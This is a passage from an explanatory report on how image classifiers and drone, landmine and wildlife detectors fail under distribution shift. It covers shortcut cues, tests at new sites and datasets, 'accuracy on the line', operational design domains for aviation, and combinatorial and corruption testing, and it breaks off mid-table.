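If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst of the 50 models is about half a point on the ordinary test and about 11 points on the pixelated images. On ObjectNet their scores were close, but they often failed on different pictures. Two models disagreed on 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, compared with 25 per cent of ordinary images from the same classes. Part of that increase is expected, because harder pictures leave more room for different wrong answers. A larger model with far more pretraining data scored 86.2 per cent on the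 ordinary test, but its accuracy on low-contrast images still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions with different random seeds and tested them on a type of camera absent from training. The versions' scores varied more on the new camera type than on the ordinary test. Only 287 test images came from the new type, but chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference in spread. Two versions had nearly identical confidence patterns on all four camera types used in training but clearly different patterns on the new one.

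An ordinary validation score cannot distinguish such models, because it estimates error on the training distribution, where they tie. If two models give different answers on a share q of the pictures in that distribution, their error rates can differ by at most q. For the shape and sky rules, q is zero, so adding more validation pictures would not separate them. The 50 ImageNet networks disagreed on some ordinary pictures, but their scores differed by no more than chance would produce. A higher ordinary score also did not reliably go with a higher score on the corrupted images, so picking the top scorer would have been close to picking at random.

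In some cases, the model with the higher validation score is the worse choice for use in practice. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn round suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the doctors knew that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignores them can score lower on the ordinary test. But the marks will be missing if the model is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

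### Text and symbols in thermal footage

Drone footage also contains such marks. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* reviews nine public thermal datasets, five of which have text or symbols over the picture, including timestamps, compass headings, temperature scales and aiming marks. Some datasets also have watermarks. The paper warns that such overlays can act as misleading cues and encourage shortcut learning.

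A developer could create a shortcut by combining drone footage that all has timestamps with bird footage that has none, because the timestamp would then predict the class perfectly. An aiming mark could also reveal where the drone is, if the camera operator kept it on the target. Both cues would disappear on a delivery drone whose camera records video without timestamps or aiming marks. Losing these cues might explain some of the drop in accuracy when thermal detectors move between datasets, but the cameras and the conventions for drawing bounding boxes also change.

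The developer can check whether the detector is using the timestamp overlay by adding the same one to footage that lacks it and seeing if the output changes. Covering the overlays in every training picture would remove the cue, but it cannot restore the part of the scene beneath them.

### How to find a shortcut

Waterbirds and the pneumonia scans are better evidence than the popular folklore about an army tank detector, because researchers measured the failures. In the tank story, a network learned to detect tanks in photographs, until someone noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken in different light from those without. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this probably never happened, and *Detecting Tanks* quotes a text from 1992 that already calls it a legend.

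The simplest check is to split the test pictures by a suspected cue and report the accuracy on the worst group. This works only if someone suspects the cue and every group has enough pictures. If the company has only 20 pictures of birds against a blue sky and the detector gets 16 right, its accuracy on that group is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Swapping backgrounds is a more direct test of whether a model relies on the background. A tester pastes the same bird onto several skies and counts how often the model's answer changes. The bird is identical each time, so its shape cannot explain a change. However, rough edges from the cutting could affect the result, so the tester should also paste birds back onto their own backgrounds as a control.

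An occlusion test doesn't need a second background. The tester covers one patch of the picture at a time with plain grey and records how far the "drone" score falls. If covering the sky lowers the score more than covering the drone does, the detector probably relies on the sky. But a grey square is also an unfamiliar input, so it may change the score even when it hides nothing the detector uses.

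A saliency map shows which pixels affect the output most. The basic version computes ∂z/∂x for each pixel value x, where z is the raw score for the class, and draws pixels with large derivatives brightly. *When data is messy* (2020) gives an example in which the most significant pixels for "tench", a kind of fish, showed fingers on a green background. Most of the photographs of tench showed people holding their catch. Such a map can suggest a shortcut that nobody had thought of, and a tester can then confirm it by swapping or covering that feature in the image.

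Some saliency methods produce convincing maps that have little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two checks, one that replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and another that retrains the network on random labels. A map that depends on what the network learned should change in both cases. Maps from guided backpropagation, a method that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. They mostly traced edges, so the outline of a bird would appear whether or not the network had learned anything about birds. Plain derivative maps did change. Passing these checks is still weak evidence that a map is correct, and even a correct map shows only where the network is sensitive, so bright pixels on a drone could reflect its shape, its texture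 or a halo from sharpening.

### When the background is useful evidence

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to treating every link between object and background as spurious. Surroundings often carry real information, especially when the object is unclear. They compared a classifier's accuracy on whole pictures with its accuracy on crops round the object. They also tested a combination that uses the crop's answer when its confidence, weighted by how much the crop looks like a complete object, is higher than that of the whole picture:

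| Test pictures | Whole picture (%) | Crop (%) | Combination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Species of fungi | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Dog breeds on switched backgrounds | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |

Context helped with fungi, probably because many species grow in particular surroundings. It greatly reduced performance on the dogs, because that test was designed to change the background that went with each breed. The combination was best in the first three tests but scored 11 points below the crop in the last. The comparison slightly understates the value of crops, since the program that made them sometimes selected the wrong object.

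Bayes' rule explains both results. If an object's shape doesn't depend on the background once its class is known, then

odds of bird to drone = odds given the background × strength of the shape evidence

Suppose the delivery drone passes a gull colony where birds outnumber drones by 20 to 1, and a blurred blob looks twice as much like a drone as like a bird. The combined odds are 20 × 1/2, or 10 to 1 for a bird, so using the background gives a better guess than shape alone. If the gulls leave for the winter and birds and drones become equally common, the odds should be 2 to 1 for a drone, but a detector that still applies the summer ratio will wrongly favour a bird by 10 to 1. For a close, sharp object whose shape favours "drone" by 1,000 to 1, the ratio hardly matters in either season. Context therefore helps most when the object is unclear and its link with the background is stable.

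The review *Context in object detection* (2025) adds that surroundings can help a detector identify a partly hidden object and narrow its search to places where an object is likely. Narrowing the search saves computing time, but it is dangerous for collision avoidance, because a bird in an unexpected place can still hit the drone. The detector can reasonably use the background to help decide whether a blob is a bird or a drone, but it should not ignore a blob because of the background.

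## Tests on new sites, cameras and datasets

Testing at a site that supplied no training images often reveals a shortcut that an ordinary held-out test cannot, because the shortcut works at every training site. For example, a detector that has learned the look of one harbour will probably score lower at another, even if nobody suspected it was using that cue.

### Holding out whole sites

Suppose the delivery company has labelled footage from six sites. It trains a detector on five of them, tests it on the sixth, and repeats the process until every site has been the test site once. Researchers call this leave-one-site-out testing. If the six detectors find 93, 92, 91, 91, 90 and 47 per cent of the drones at their test sites, the average is 84 per cent, although no single result is close to that.

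The spread of results across sites matters more than the average when predicting performance at a new site. If the six sites are a fair sample of the places where the drones will fly, a seventh site has about a one in seven chance of being worse than all of them. With K sites, the chance is about 1/(K + 1), and filming more footage at the same sites would not change it.

The same design works for cameras, seasons and whole datasets, but it is hard to change only one thing at a time. If every site has its own camera, holding out a site also holds out a camera, and either the new site or the new camera could cause a drop in performance.

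In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran an early test of generalisation to new locations using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph animals when heat or motion triggers them. They used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with ten locations for training, nine for testing and one for validation. For comparison, they also tested at the ten training locations, using images from odd days after training on even days. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have introduced seasonal changes in vegetation and species. The separate validation location let them decide when to stop training without looking at the nine test locations.

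Their classifier's error was 19.1 per cent at familiar locations and 41.0 per cent at new ones. When it saw only a crop round the animal, the figures were 8.1 and 19.6 per cent. Removing most of the background in this way more than halved the error in both places, but error was still more than twice as high at new locations. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets of locations, so it probably does not explain the difference.

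### A matrix of thermal drone detectors

With several datasets, researchers can train a detector on each one and test every detector on all of them. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* did this with three public datasets:

- **CST Anti-UAV** has about 238,000 frames in 220 recordings, made from rotating platforms and from drones. It uses 120 recordings for training, 40 for validation and 60 for testing.
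- **Hamburg2** has 66,438 frames. Its training footage comes from a harbour and its test footage from a university campus.
- **LRDDv3** has 29,630 thermal frames filmed from a flying drone, with targets up to 200 metres away. It reserves 13 recordings for testing.

No test recording supplied any training frames. The detector was always the large version of YOLOv8, from a widely used family of fast detectors called YOLO, and it started each time from random weights. The table gives mAP at a required overlap of 0.25, which is lenient about the exact position of a box:

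| Trained on | Tested on CST | Tested on Hamburg2 | Tested on LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2 | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.002 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.418 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector trained on CST missed 99.9 per cent of the drones in LRDDv3, and 97.6 per cent of its detections were false. The detector trained on Hamburg2 missed almost every drone in LRDDv3, but its share of false detections was 0.000 because it reported almost nothing. Anyone checking only false detections would therefore have overlooked the failure.

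Part of the drop from 0.747 to 0.010 arises because LRDDv3 is a harder test. Even the detector trained on LRDDv3 scores only 0.418 there, so the drop splits roughly into

0.747 − 0.010 = (0.747 − 0.418) + (0.418 − 0.010)

The first bracket, 0.329, reflects the difficulty of the test, and the second, 0.408, reflects training on the wrong data. The split is rough because LRDDv3 has only 18,460 training frames, compared with 124,301 for CST, and a detector trained on LRDDv3 might do better with more frames.

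Transfer between two datasets can also work much better in one direction than the other. A detector trained on LRDDv3 scored 0.426 on CST, but one trained on CST scored 0.010 on LRDDv3. The difference may arise partly because LRDDv3 shows temperature in false colours while the other datasets use greyscale, but the viewpoints and scenes also differ, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. The amount of training data does not explain the difference, since LRDDv3 has the fewest training frames and still transferred better to CST than Hamburg2 did.

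On Hamburg2, both detectors trained on other datasets beat the one trained on Hamburg2, except at strict overlap thresholds, where differences in how the datasets draw boxes matter more. Hamburg2's training footage comes from a harbour and its test footage from a campus, so its own detector was also tested on a new site. Training on varied footage from elsewhere apparently helped more than training on footage from one harbour, even though the harbour footage came from the same cameras as the test footage.

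### Missed drones, and data against architecture

A detector can have a good mAP and still miss many objects at the threshold in use. The CST detector with an mAP of 0.747 missed 53.7 per cent of drones on its own dataset. Among seven YOLO models trained and tested on CST, the lowest miss rate was 41.9 per cent, and 36.7 per cent of that model's detections were false. Another model missed 47.1 per cent of drones, but only 4.7 per cent of its detections were false.

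Those seven models differed in size and design, but their mAP on CST ranged only from 0.648 to 0.759. Changing the training data raised the large YOLOv8's mAP on CST from 0.131 to 0.747. The paper concludes that the composition of the training data matters more than the architecture. However, it compared architectures only within the YOLO family and only on the dataset they were trained on, so it could not show whether some designs generalise better to new data.

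Some of the difference in miss rate between two datasets may come from target size rather than site or camera. On CST, targets with an area under 64 pixels were missed 70.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for those between 256 and 1,024 pixels. At these rates, a test with 80 per cent of its drones in the smaller group and the rest in the larger one would have a miss rate of about 63 per cent. With the proportions reversed, the miss rate would be about 42 per cent. A higher miss rate on a test filmed from further away could therefore be mistaken for a failure to generalise.

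Temperature has a similar effect. The detector missed 65.3 per cent of targets when a drone was about as warm as its surroundings, and 37.7 per cent otherwise. Reporting results separately by target size and thermal contrast would show how much of a drop in performance remains when these are equal.

### Landmines in Italy and the United States

*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) is a landmine detection benchmark built from pictures of harmless copies of two kinds of mine lying on the ground. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detectors from nine families on footage from Italy, then tested them on new footage from Italy and on 4,436 images from the United States. The American images differ from the Italian ones in terrain, vegetation, viewpoint and distance, and in the size and colour of the mines. The researchers chose each detector's final weights and confidence threshold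 using Italian validation images, as a team would have to do before moving to an unfamiliar country.

All 35 detectors did worse in the United States, by very different amounts. These five show the range, with mAP at a required overlap of 0.5:

| Detector | mAP, Italy | mAP, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.675 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.575 |
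| YOLOv12 Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.397 |
| YOLO26 Nano | 0.874 | 0.235 | 0.785 | 0.194 |
| RT-DETR XLarge | 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.702 | 0.184 |

YOLOv12 Small ranked first of the 35 detectors in Italy but 15th in the United States, while RF-DETR Large rose from 18th to first. All had trained on the same landmine images, yet the gap between the best and worst scores was 0.15 in Italy and 0.61 in the United States. The choice of detector therefore mattered far more at the new site than the Italian scores suggested.

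The benchmark does not show which part of a detector's design helps. RF-DETR starts from DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels, so its advantage may come from that pretraining. Faster R-CNN, an older design, received larger input images than most of the others, which may have helped it detect small mines. Bigger models in the same family did not reliably do better. The best detector was also slow. It processed 22 frames per second on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 401 for YOLOv12 Small, and would run more slowly on a drone's onboard computer.

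Labelling mistakes can look like a failure to generalise. In the original version of this dataset, the American labels had the two kinds of mine swapped. With those labels, five YOLOv8 detectors averaged an mAP of 69.4 per cent in Italy and 10.1 per cent in the United States. Correcting the swap, with no change to the detectors, raised the American score to 35.0 per cent. The swap therefore accounted for about 25 of the 59 points lost.

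Lekhak and colleagues then redrew the labels for the whole dataset, adding missing mines and tightening loose boxes. YOLOv8 detectors trained on the new labels averaged 87.5 per cent on the Italian test images. The same detections scored 43.0 per cent against the old labels. That drop was about as large as the one from moving to the American images, where the detectors scored 42.9 per cent against the new labels.

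The test sets also differed in the share of images containing mines, which was 27 per cent in the Italian set and 81 per cent in the American one. Images without mines can only produce false alarms, so having fewer of them probably raised the American scores, and the real loss may be larger than the table shows.

### Three million wildlife pictures

The obvious remedy for these drops is to train on images from more places. In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on camera-trap images from 18 studies in ten American states. They withheld a random 10 per cent of their almost three million images for testing. The classifier sorted images into 58 classes of animal or other subject, plus an "empty" class, and got 96.8 per cent of the withheld images right.

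They then tested the model on four datasets not used in training. Accuracy was 91.3 per cent on images from Saskatchewan in Canada, 56.2 per cent on the Caltech collection from the American Southwest, 50.7 per cent on a third dataset, and 36.3 per cent on one from Missouri. Part of the fall may reflect leakage in the original test, because camera traps often take several pictures of the same animal in a row and a random split can put near-identical images in both the training and test sets. Even so, the scores on the four outside datasets differ by up to 55 points, so a result from one would have been a poor guide to the others.

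Accuracy on the outside images rose as Tabak and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from one to three, then six, and so on up to 18.

Their second model, which decided only whether a picture contained an animal, did better. It was right on 97.3 per cent of the withheld American images, and on 90.6, 93.9 and 94.1 per cent of images from South Africa, New Zealand and Tanzania, despite different landscapes and many species it had never seen. It probably did better largely because it could recognise that an animal was present without knowing its species. A drone that has to avoid a bird doesn't need to know the species either, but a distant bird usually looks much smaller in the picture than an animal near a camera trap. Accuracy can also overstate how well a model does this task. If 80 per cent of the pictures are empty, a program that always answers "empty" scores 80 per cent.

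The choice of test images can hide failures of this kind. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a wildlife classifier on images from the African savanna and the American Southwest, a severe change of location. Its African images are single-animal crops that an animal detector found with confidence above 0.7. This test can measure how well the classifier names animals, but it leaves out animals the detector missed.

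### Accuracy on the line

The landmine rankings changed after the move, but in many other tests the models that do best on familiar data also do best on new data. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. The points often fell close to a straight line. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, as with the re-collected ImageNet pictures, but the models ranked in largely the same order.

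The line appears most clearly after a rescaling with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It turns 50 per cent into 0 and 90 per cent into 1.28. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

If a is −0.5 and b is 1, models with 90 and 95 per cent accuracy on familiar data get about 78 and 87 per cent on new data, so a five-point difference between them grows to about nine points.

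For satellite photographs from later years, the line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between models. Neural networks and much simpler methods fell on the same line, and longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along it. For wildlife cameras at new locations, the line accounted for 88 per cent of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54 per cent among models trained from scratch.

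Miller and colleagues explain how such a line could arise with a simple model. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points with spread σ, centred on μ and −μ in a space of d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(m), where

m = θ·μ / (σ|θ|)

In the new setting, the centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

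m′ = (α/γ) × m + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ)/|θ|

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The last term is therefore small, with a typical size proportional to 1/√d, and all the classifiers lie close to a line with slope α/γ.

The argument holds only if the change is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. A grey sky breaks this condition for a detector that tells drones from birds by the colour of the sky. That detector would fall far below the line, while one that relied on shape would not.

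Real exceptions can be just as large. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital. Models with 95 per cent accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one. Differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue caused much of the shift. The linear trend was also weak for some artificial changes, such as adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images.

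A line that fits many models well can also be poor at predicting the ranking of the best few. The line is easiest to see when the models range from very weak to very strong, but a company usually chooses between candidates with similar scores. The landmine detectors all scored between 0.755 and 0.908 in Italy, and those scores predicted their American ranking poorly.

Even if the line fits perfectly, the delivery company needs to know a and b to predict how often its detector will fail at a new site. To find them, someone has to test several models on labelled images from that site.

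### Effective robustness

The line also helps distinguish a model that copes well with change from one that is better at everything. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on new data minus the accuracy the line predicts from its score on familiar data. In the example above, the line predicts that a model with 90 per cent on familiar data will get 78 per cent on new data. If it gets 84 per cent, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

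Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses the same name for a different quantity, new accuracy divided by familiar accuracy. The two definitions can rank models in opposite orders. A model that scores 90 per cent on familiar data and 78 per cent on new data is on the example line and has a ratio of 0.87. A model that scores 95 and 86 per cent has a higher ratio, 0.91, but falls about a point below the line. In Ponnock's experiments with image classifiers, the ratio rose with longer training while the measure based on the line fell, so a claim that training made a model "more robust" can depend on the definition.

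Neither definition measures safety. A detector that finds 60 per cent of birds at both its training site and a new site shows no drop in performance, but it still misses four in ten birds at each.

### Predictions without images from the new site

A developer would save much work if familiar images alone could show which model will cope best elsewhere. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose a score for this. They give a model pairs of images that show the same class, or two X-rays of the same patient, and compute S, the average squared difference between its two outputs. They do the same with unrelated images to get R. The score is

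1 − S/R

If S is 0.2 and R is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A high score means the model's answers depend mainly on the subject of the picture and little on incidental differences.

The score ranked 27 ImageNet classifiers in nearly the same order as their accuracy on five kinds of changed images. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was between 0.905 and 0.984. It was still between 0.662 and 0.949 after controlling for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so the score added information beyond that accuracy.

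The results for medical images were weaker. Across 44 chest X-ray models and four outside datasets, the score's rank correlation with performance averaged 0.715, compared with 0.727 for the ordinary test score on the original hospital's images. A team that already had an ordinary labelled test would therefore have gained little on average. On one dataset that covered only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.311, but a version of the score restricted to pneumonia reached 0.663.

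The score is also unlikely to reveal a shortcut that works throughout the familiar data. If the colour of the sky predicts the class, a detector that uses only the sky would answer consistently and score very well.

Other methods predict performance from unlabelled images of the new setting, for example by checking how confident a model is on them or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current prediction methods fail when classes are strongly tied to irrelevant attributes, and work better on groups of images without such a tie. The methods are therefore least reliable where shortcuts make an ordinary test misleading.

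### Whether broad pretraining closes the gap

Large image-and-text models are trained on so many kinds of picture that it is hard to define what counts as new to them. CLIP, which learned to match pictures from the web with their captions, did much better than earlier classifiers on tests with sketches, artworks and other unusual versions of familiar objects. This may be because it learned to recognise objects in any style, or because its training data already included many sketches.

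*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the second explanation by removing training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's images were. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than comparable models trained on ImageNet. Near-copies of the test images were therefore not the main reason CLIP generalised well.

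*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) looked at whole styles of image and reached a less favourable conclusion. It found that CLIP's apparent robustness on sketches and artworks often comes from training data that includes such styles. The two results are compatible because removing the sketches that most resemble the test images leaves many others from which a model can learn the style.

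It makes no difference to the delivery company whether a model works at dusk because it generalises or because its training data included dusk scenes. The distinction matters when the company uses a published score to predict performance in conditions that are rare in web images, such as a ten-pixel bird in thermal footage.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on more styles of image improved performance on a new style. Adding some classes in a given style did not always help with other classes in that style, but it helped more when the added classes were varied. By analogy, training on pictures of crows at dusk may do little to help a model recognise herons at dusk unless the training set also shows many other things at dusk.

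Further training on a narrow dataset can also undo some of the benefit of pretraining. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet departed from the usual line when they classified CIFAR-10 pictures without further training, but returned to it after training on CIFAR-10. In the landmine benchmark, YOLO-World was pretrained on images and text, but after training on the Italian images it scored 0.417 to 0.513 in the United States, within the range of the ordinary YOLO models. Pretraining brought lasting gains in other cases, including the wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may help there, but help less with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

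More recent models still have trouble with unusual images. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten image-and-text models on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects that were inconspicuous in the scene or had an unusual form. All ten did noticeably worse than on ordinary examples. Part of this drop follows from the design, because Lin and colleagues chose objects that other image-and-text models matched poorly with their names. The training data of most leading models are secret, so nobody can check directly which images are new to them.

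Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, used the number of public photographs of a species as a rough substitute for the number in a model's training data. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, to name the species in 10,000 pictures of vertebrates that live in Colombia. It named the exact species in 9.5 per cent of all the pictures and 4.5 per cent of the bird pictures. Accuracy was low for species with few public photographs and rose mainly once a species had hundreds or thousands. Models from Anthropic and Google showed a similar pattern.

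The low average overstates how badly the model would do in ordinary use, because the sample gave rare species much more weight than they would have in the field, and the model had to name a species even when it was unsure. When it misidentified a bird, it usually still named one from the right order, or at least another bird. That would be good enough for a drone, but these were photographs people had taken of animals, and few would resemble a distant speck in the sky.

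### Testing in the place of use

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue from results like these that a test score carries over to a new setting only if the test images vary in the same ways as the images there. In open surroundings, distance, angle, background and other species combine in so many ways that no test set can cover them. They say that, until someone finds a better general test, the only true evaluation for a particular use is a test on data from that use. They want authors to state the conditions in which a score should hold, and to offer tools that let people run a model on their own labelled images.

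The argument holds for error rates. The CST detector's score on its home dataset gave no sign that it would miss 99.9 per cent of the drones in LRDDv3, and no method described here could have predicted that figure without labelled images from LRDDv3.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray go too far when they treat most measures of transfer as severely misleading. They cite the fall to 36 per cent in the study by Tabak and colleagues, but leave out the same study's 91 per cent in Saskatchewan. Miller and colleagues showed that many rankings of models hold when the setting changes, so a test elsewhere can still help a company choose a model. Testing at several new sites also gives an idea of how large a drop to expect, which a company needs to know before it has any footage from the next site.

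A test in the place of use samples only some of the conditions there. If the delivery company labels images from a new harbour in June, it learns how the detector performs there in June. In October, migrating birds, low sun and fog may make the images as different from the training data as images from another site would be.

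## Tests that cover a declared operating domain

The delivery company can prepare for October by listing the conditions in which its drones will fly, including low sun, fog and migrating birds, and checking whether its test images contain them. These declared conditions are the operational design domain. A test plan based on them deliberately includes difficult conditions, whereas a test at a new site includes only the conditions that occurred during filming.

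Carmakers developed the idea of an operational design domain and use the term for the conditions in which a whole vehicle should work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that aviation uses the term differently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and keeps "operational design domain" for a more detailed list that applies only to the part containing the trained network. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, gives brightness, contrast and blur from a vibrating camera as examples of parameters that engineers may need to add to the detailed list. The network's output depends on an image's contrast, for example, even though a pilot doesn't need to know it.

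### From a list of conditions to a test plan

Cima and colleagues declare the conditions for their traffic detection system in a table of operating parameters. Five of them clearly affect the image:

| Parameter | Declared range | Main effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 300 feet to at least 15,000 feet above ground | how much detail the ground shows behind other aircraft |
| Pitch | −30° to 30° | moves the horizon up or down |
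| Roll | −60° to 60° | tilts the horizon and everything else in view |
| Time of day | one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset | glare, shadows and colour |
| Weather | good enough for visual flight in daytime | haze and cloud |

To turn these ranges into a test plan, engineers divide each one into levels and estimate how much flying will happen at each level. They then count the test images at each level and collect more where there are too few. Werner and colleagues include expected distributions as well as ranges in the detailed list. Engineers cannot tell from a range alone whether a steep turn is routine or rare.

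Roll is a simple example. Suppose the company has 10,000 test images and expects its aircraft to fly as follows:

| Roll angle, left or right | Expected share of flying (%) | Images needed to match | Images in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10° | 80 | 8,000 | 9,700 |
| 10° to 30° | 15 | 1,500 | 290 |
| 30° to 60° | 5 | 500 | 10 |

The images span the whole declared range, but the ten in the last row may all come from one turn. The company could film more steep turns or, more cheaply, rotate some of its existing images. Rotation tilts the horizon correctly but does not add the motion blur of a real turn. EASA accepts that developers may fill gaps with altered or synthetic images.

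Some parameters need replacing before they are useful. For example, the sun's height and its angle from the direction the camera points would be better parameters than the time of day. One hour after sunrise, the sun is about 14 degrees above the horizon at the equator in March, but less than 4 degrees above it in Oslo in late December. The glare is very different, although both moments are just inside the declared range. The sun's height and angle also depend on latitude, season and heading, so EASA lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another.

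### Where birds enter the list

Cima and colleagues list no operating parameter for other objects in the air, such as birds. The company could add birds to the plan as objects that the system must detect, which means adding a class and a required recall, or as part of the surroundings, like cloud, so that the test images contain birds but the correct output is still "no aircraft". Treating birds as surroundings would be enough for a system that only warns pilots about other aircraft, but a delivery drone that has to dodge birds needs to detect them.

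If nobody lists birds in either way, a test set with no birds can cover 100 per cent of the declared domain, and a reader could not tell from the coverage report that anything was missing.

A vague entry in the list of operating conditions is little help. If the entry is only "birds: yes or no", one picture of a crow is enough to cover birds. A useful entry would specify the bird's apparent size, its wing position, whether it is alone or in a flock, and what is behind it.

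The altitude limit matters for birds too. The declared domain begins at 300 feet (about 90 metres), but a delivery drone flies below that height on every delivery. Tests for this domain would therefore leave out part of every flight, even if the drone used the same camera and network.

### Counting combinations

A test set can contain every level of every parameter and still miss important combinations. For instance, if all the steep turns took place at noon, no image combines a steep turn with a low sun. Suppose the company chooses eight parameters: altitude, pitch, roll, sun position, weather, background, kind of object and distance to the object. With five levels for each parameter, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Filming each one for a minute would take 271 days of non-stop flying.

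Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests. It requires only that every level of each parameter appear at least once with every level of every other parameter. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 700. A single test includes 28 of these, one for each pair of parameters, so the company needs at least 25 tests.

Forty-nine tests are enough for full pairwise coverage, one for each choice of a and b from 0 to 6. In each test, the first parameter takes level b and the other seven take levels a, a + b, a + 2b and so on up to a + 6b, each replaced by its remainder after division by 7. The levels of any two parameters determine a and b, so every pair of levels occurs in exactly one test. This method produces seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, but the company has only five. It can replace levels 5 and 6 with any of the others without losing a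 pair that it needs.

Pairwise coverage leaves out most combinations of three or more conditions. A drone's detector might find a gull in low sun or during a steep turn, but miss it when the drone turns steeply into low sun. Three parameters with five levels each have 125 combinations, so 49 tests can cover at most 39 per cent of them. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 125 tests.

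One test per combination also gives little information about how often the detector fails there. A detector that misses half of all gulls in low sun has an even chance of passing a single test. If it misses 10 per cent of them, the company needs 29 independent images to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss, because the chance of seeing none is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05. At 29 images each, the 49 tests would need 1,421 images, which is still a modest number.

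A company could repeat tests most often where a miss would be most dangerous. *Data-centric ODD Characterization for ML-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes a method from the car industry that divides an operating domain into small parts, limits the safety-relevant parameters in each, and gives each part its own validation tests.

### Covering every combination that matters

Pairwise coverage may be too weak for a safety-critical aircraft system. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, require tests of every combination that is both possible and relevant to safety. Their measure is

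coverage = combinations with at least one test / combinations that remain after exclusions

and the result must equal 1. Before counting, engineers merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then exclude combinations that are physically impossible or clearly harmless, and keep any that they are unsure about. The method also produces a list of the untested combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

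Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are numbers such as altitude difference and vertical speed. They initially divided four of these inputs into 100, 32, 32 and 60 levels, which gives about 6.1 million combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work would cover less than a third of these, even if every row fell in a different combination. They used the laws of motion to exclude about 60 per cent of the combinations. For example, two aircraft that are seconds from their closest approach can collide only if their altitudes are already similar.

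The method would be harder to apply to a camera. No law of motion determines how a heron looks against a wet roof, so engineers could exclude fewer combinations. The method also works only for parameters that have a natural order, such as altitude, or that engineers can convert into ordered ones. Bird species have no natural order, so the company could use wingspan and speed instead, although two birds of the same size and speed can still look different.

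Full coverage also does not prove that a system is safe. A combination counts as covered after one test, even if the system fails it. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour.

### Corruption tests

Collecting real images of every condition is expensive, so developers often distort images they already have. A corruption test applies the same distortion at several strengths, usually without changing the labels. ImageNet-C, a widely used example for image classifiers, has 15 kinds of distortion, including random noise, several types of blur, snow and fog, each at five severities.

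The score comes from adding up errors over the severities. Suppose two detectors miss the following percentages of birds as artificial fog gets thicker:

| | No fog | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's detector | 10 | 12 | 16 | 25 | 42 | 65 |
| Reference detector | 15 | 20 | 28 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

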